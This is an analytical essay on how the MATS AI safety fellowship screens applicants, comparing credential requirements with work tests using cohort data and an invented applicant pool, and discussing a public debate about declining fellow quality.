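Selectors rarely learn whether a screening rule has rejected good candidates, because they don't see how the people they turned away would have done. MATS has a little evidence from cohort 10.0, in which some empirical applicants reached the last stage even though the normal process had rejected them. These applicants bypassed a cutoff based mainly on an application score, but screening by credentials raises the same problem.

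MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three such routes. MATS advanced 14 people because their coding scores were in the top 10%, and streams later ranked five of them (36%). Another 14 were the Nanda trainees covered in the previous section, and streams ranked 57% of them. The third group were people a language model had recommended for particular streams. Excluding those recommended only for Nanda's stream, there were 118, and streams ranked 13 of them (11%). Streams ranked 19% of all empirical applicants at this stage.

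MATS concludes that the coding route clearly helped, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. But those 14 had an average application score of 0.06, while the people who advanced for their coding averaged 2.55 and the applicants MATS rejected averaged 1.78. If the score alone had decided who advanced, the rejected applicants couldn't have averaged higher than these 14. Either something else affected the decision, or the scores in the table aren't the ones MATS used.

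Comparing the five of 14 (36%) with the usual 19% is safer. The 95% interval for the coding group runs from 16% to 61%, which includes the usual rate. If each of the 14 had the usual chance of a ranking, five or more would be ranked about one time in ten. This suggests that the 14 were at least not much worse than the people who advanced normally.

Nanda's trainees may owe their rankings to his process. Another nine of his trainees passed the normal cutoff, and streams ranked five of them (56%). His trainees therefore did about as well whether or not they passed the cutoff, although 23 people are too few to rule out a large difference.

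These cases show that a cutoff can exclude people whom mentors want, but not how many, because MATS picked these applicants for some other strength. They don't represent the 892 empirical applicants who got no exception and were rejected. MATS could get a better estimate by advancing 50 of those 892 at random. If streams ranked five of the 50, MATS could infer that the cutoff had excluded roughly 90 people whom mentors would have ranked, though the uncertainty would still be wide.

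### Comparing screening rules on an invented pool

Nobody has run that experiment, so the clearest way to compare rules is with an invented example. It uses the same pool of 1,000 applicants as the section on MATS's records. Of the 200 people with a credential, 60 are strong, as are 120 of the 800 without one. The work test has the same lenient and strict bars as before. Suppose the fellowship has 90 places and each test takes half an hour to mark.

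| Rule | Tests marked | Strong people admitted | Places for people without the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only people with the credential, at the lenient bar | 200 | 48 | 0 |
| Test everyone at the strict bar and draw 90 of the 113 who pass | 1,000 | 57 | 65 |
| Test everyone at the strict bar and admit people with the credential first | 1,000 | 59 | 59 |

The gate excludes two-thirds of the strong applicants, but it reduces the number of strong people in the fellowship by only about nine. The other rules also miss most of the strong applicants, because the strict bar is hard to pass and there are only 90 places.

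The returns from testing diminish quickly. If the fellowship drew 90 names from the 200 people with the credential and tested nobody, it would get 27 strong people. Testing those 200 would take 100 hours and add 21 more, which is about five hours for each additional strong person. Testing the other 800 people would take another 400 hours and add about nine, at 43 hours each.

Whether 43 hours of marking is too much depends on who does it. A fellow works for 10 to 12 weeks, or at least 400 hours, so a programme might be willing to pay an assistant for 43 hours to fill a place with someone strong. If mentors mark the tests, they have less time for supervision, which is already scarce. Nanda's weekly meetings take nine hours per fellow over his 12-week research phase, so 43 hours would be enough for his meetings with nearly five fellows.

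The test also takes applicants' time. If it takes 12 hours, as Nanda's does, the 800 extra people spend 9,600 hours on it, or about 1,000 hours for each extra strong person admitted. A test of two and a half hours would cut that 1,000 to about 200 but would probably be less informative.

### When a gate does better

The gate selects more strong people when the credential is much more informative. If 60% of people with the credential are strong, compared with 5% of those without it, the gate admits 72 strong people, while testing everyone and drawing lots admits 54. Admitting people with the credential first raises the 54 to only 59.

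The gate gives the last places to people with the credential who cleared the lenient bar but not the strict one, whereas testing everyone gives them to people without the credential who cleared the strict bar. The choice depends on which group contains more strong people.

Clearing the strict bar multiplies the odds that someone is strong by 8, because 40% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones do it. Clearing only the lenient bar multiplies the odds by 1.6, because 40% of strong applicants and 25% of weak ones end up between the two bars. The gate therefore does better only if the credential itself multiplies the odds by more than

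8 / 1.6 = 5

The credential multiplies the odds by about 2.4 in the first pool and by 28.5 in the second, so testing everyone does better in the first.

The threshold of five depends on how good the test is. If the strict bar let through 20% of weak applicants instead of 5%, and the lenient bar 50% instead of 30%, the threshold would fall to 1.5 and the gate would do better even in the first pool. Someone who thinks AI tools have ruined take-home tests therefore has a reason to rely more on credentials, unless they can find a better test.

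Most of the credentials covered so far seem to fall well below five. An Ivy Plus degree roughly doubled the odds that an economics applicant would become an assistant professor at a top department. Years of education predict ordinary job performance even more weakly. An IMO gold medal might be strong enough for theoretical work, but only about 50 people a year win one, so a fellowship that required it couldn't fill 90 places. It could still invite medallists to take the test without requiring a medal from anyone else.

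Selectors can also give between 200 and 1,000 tests. Suppose a three-minute look at each of the 800 applications without the credential keeps 80% of the strong people and 40% of the weak ones. That leaves 368 of the 800 to take the test. If the fellowship admits everyone who clears the strict bar and gives the few remaining places to people with the credential who clear only the lenient bar, it gets about 65 strong people from 568 tests. Each of the 17 extra strong people takes about 13 hours to find, including the quick look.

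This result is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that errors in the quick look are unrelated to errors in the test. Both may favour people who write well. A reader with three minutes per application may also notice little except where the person studied, which would mean screening by university again.

### When missing good applicants costs little

Defenders of credential requirements can reply that a popular fellowship has far more good applicants than places. It will turn most of them away under any rule, so it may as well use one that takes reviewers little time.

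In the invented pool, this reply is right if there are few enough places. With 30 places, the fellowship could test just the 200 people with the credential and hold them to the strict bar. Thirty-one would pass, and about 23 of the 30 chosen would be strong. Testing the other 800 wouldn't improve on this, because someone who passes the strict bar with the credential is more likely to be strong than someone who passes without it. Testing everyone and drawing lots would yield only about 19 strong people.

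With 90 places, the fellowship can fill only 31 with these people and has to lower its standard to fill the rest. The reply therefore works only while enough people with the credential do well on the test. About 28% of applicants to MATS cohort 9.0, or roughly 360 people, had doctoral education. If MATS had admitted only these applicants, it would have had to accept one in three to fill a typical cohort of about 120 fellows. It would also have had to find the right people for each stream, because an agent foundations mentor can't use a surplus of good experimentalists.

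The reply also treats all strong applicants as equally valuable. Among economics PhD graduates, a few people publish far more than the rest, and the same may be true in alignment. One of the 180 strong applicants might do more than the next ten combined. If that person is as likely to lack the credential as any other strong applicant, the gate has a two-in-three chance of excluding them. The risk is much smaller if exceptional people usually have the credential, as IMO results suggest for some areas of mathematics.

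A credential requirement also excludes the same people every time. If three fellowships each rejected half of the strong applicants, and their mistakes were unrelated, a strong applicant who applied to all three would have a seven-in-eight chance of getting at least one place. If all three required a PhD, a strong applicant without one would have no chance. The loss may be negligible for one fellowship with 30 places, but it could be serious for the field if most programmes had the same requirement.

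### When the fellowship becomes a credential

Employers treat a place in a selective fellowship as a sign of ability, so some people apply mainly to help their careers. They may then practise whatever the selectors measure, which would make those measures less reliable (Goodhart's law).

One critic raised this worry with MATS in a public online discussion before the winter 2026 programme. MATS had claimed that its standard had risen with every cohort for four years. The critic thought that the typical fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the fellows couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The critic accepted that they might be better machine-learning researchers, but thought they would contribute less to the field than earlier fellows had.

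MATS replied that its acceptance rate had fallen sharply and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. It had also accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. The critic answered that the falling acceptance rate was part of the problem, because a more prestigious programme attracts more people who want prestige. Mentor ratings could have risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else.

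MATS largely agreed about the mentors. It said more and more of them care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and it considered this a good thing. It rejected the claim that half of fellows couldn't explain the risk, but said its workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy had drawn little interest compared with its seminars.

Both sides may be partly right. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship and 70% of them care a lot about reducing risk. If the fellowship selects for a skill unrelated to caring, about 70% of its fellows will care. Now suppose the fellowship becomes famous and another 1,000 people apply, equally skilled on average, but only 30% of them care. With the same number of places, the fellows will be more skilled because the fellowship can choose from twice as many people, but only about 50% of them will care.

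The published data don't settle the argument. Average mentor evaluations hardly changed from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, but different mentors scored each cohort, so the averages may not be comparable. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission, which fits the critic's worry but has other possible explanations.

A mentor in the discussion cared more about whether fellows wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works than about whether they worried about existential risk. The mentor found most of the projects presented at the end of a recent round shallow. Fellows have reason to prefer such projects, because a finished paper helps them get a job more than three months of careful thought does. For one cohort, the mentor had therefore chosen people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without much pressure to produce anything. An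 applicant with no PhD or coding skills wrote that mentors willing to allow this were very hard to find.
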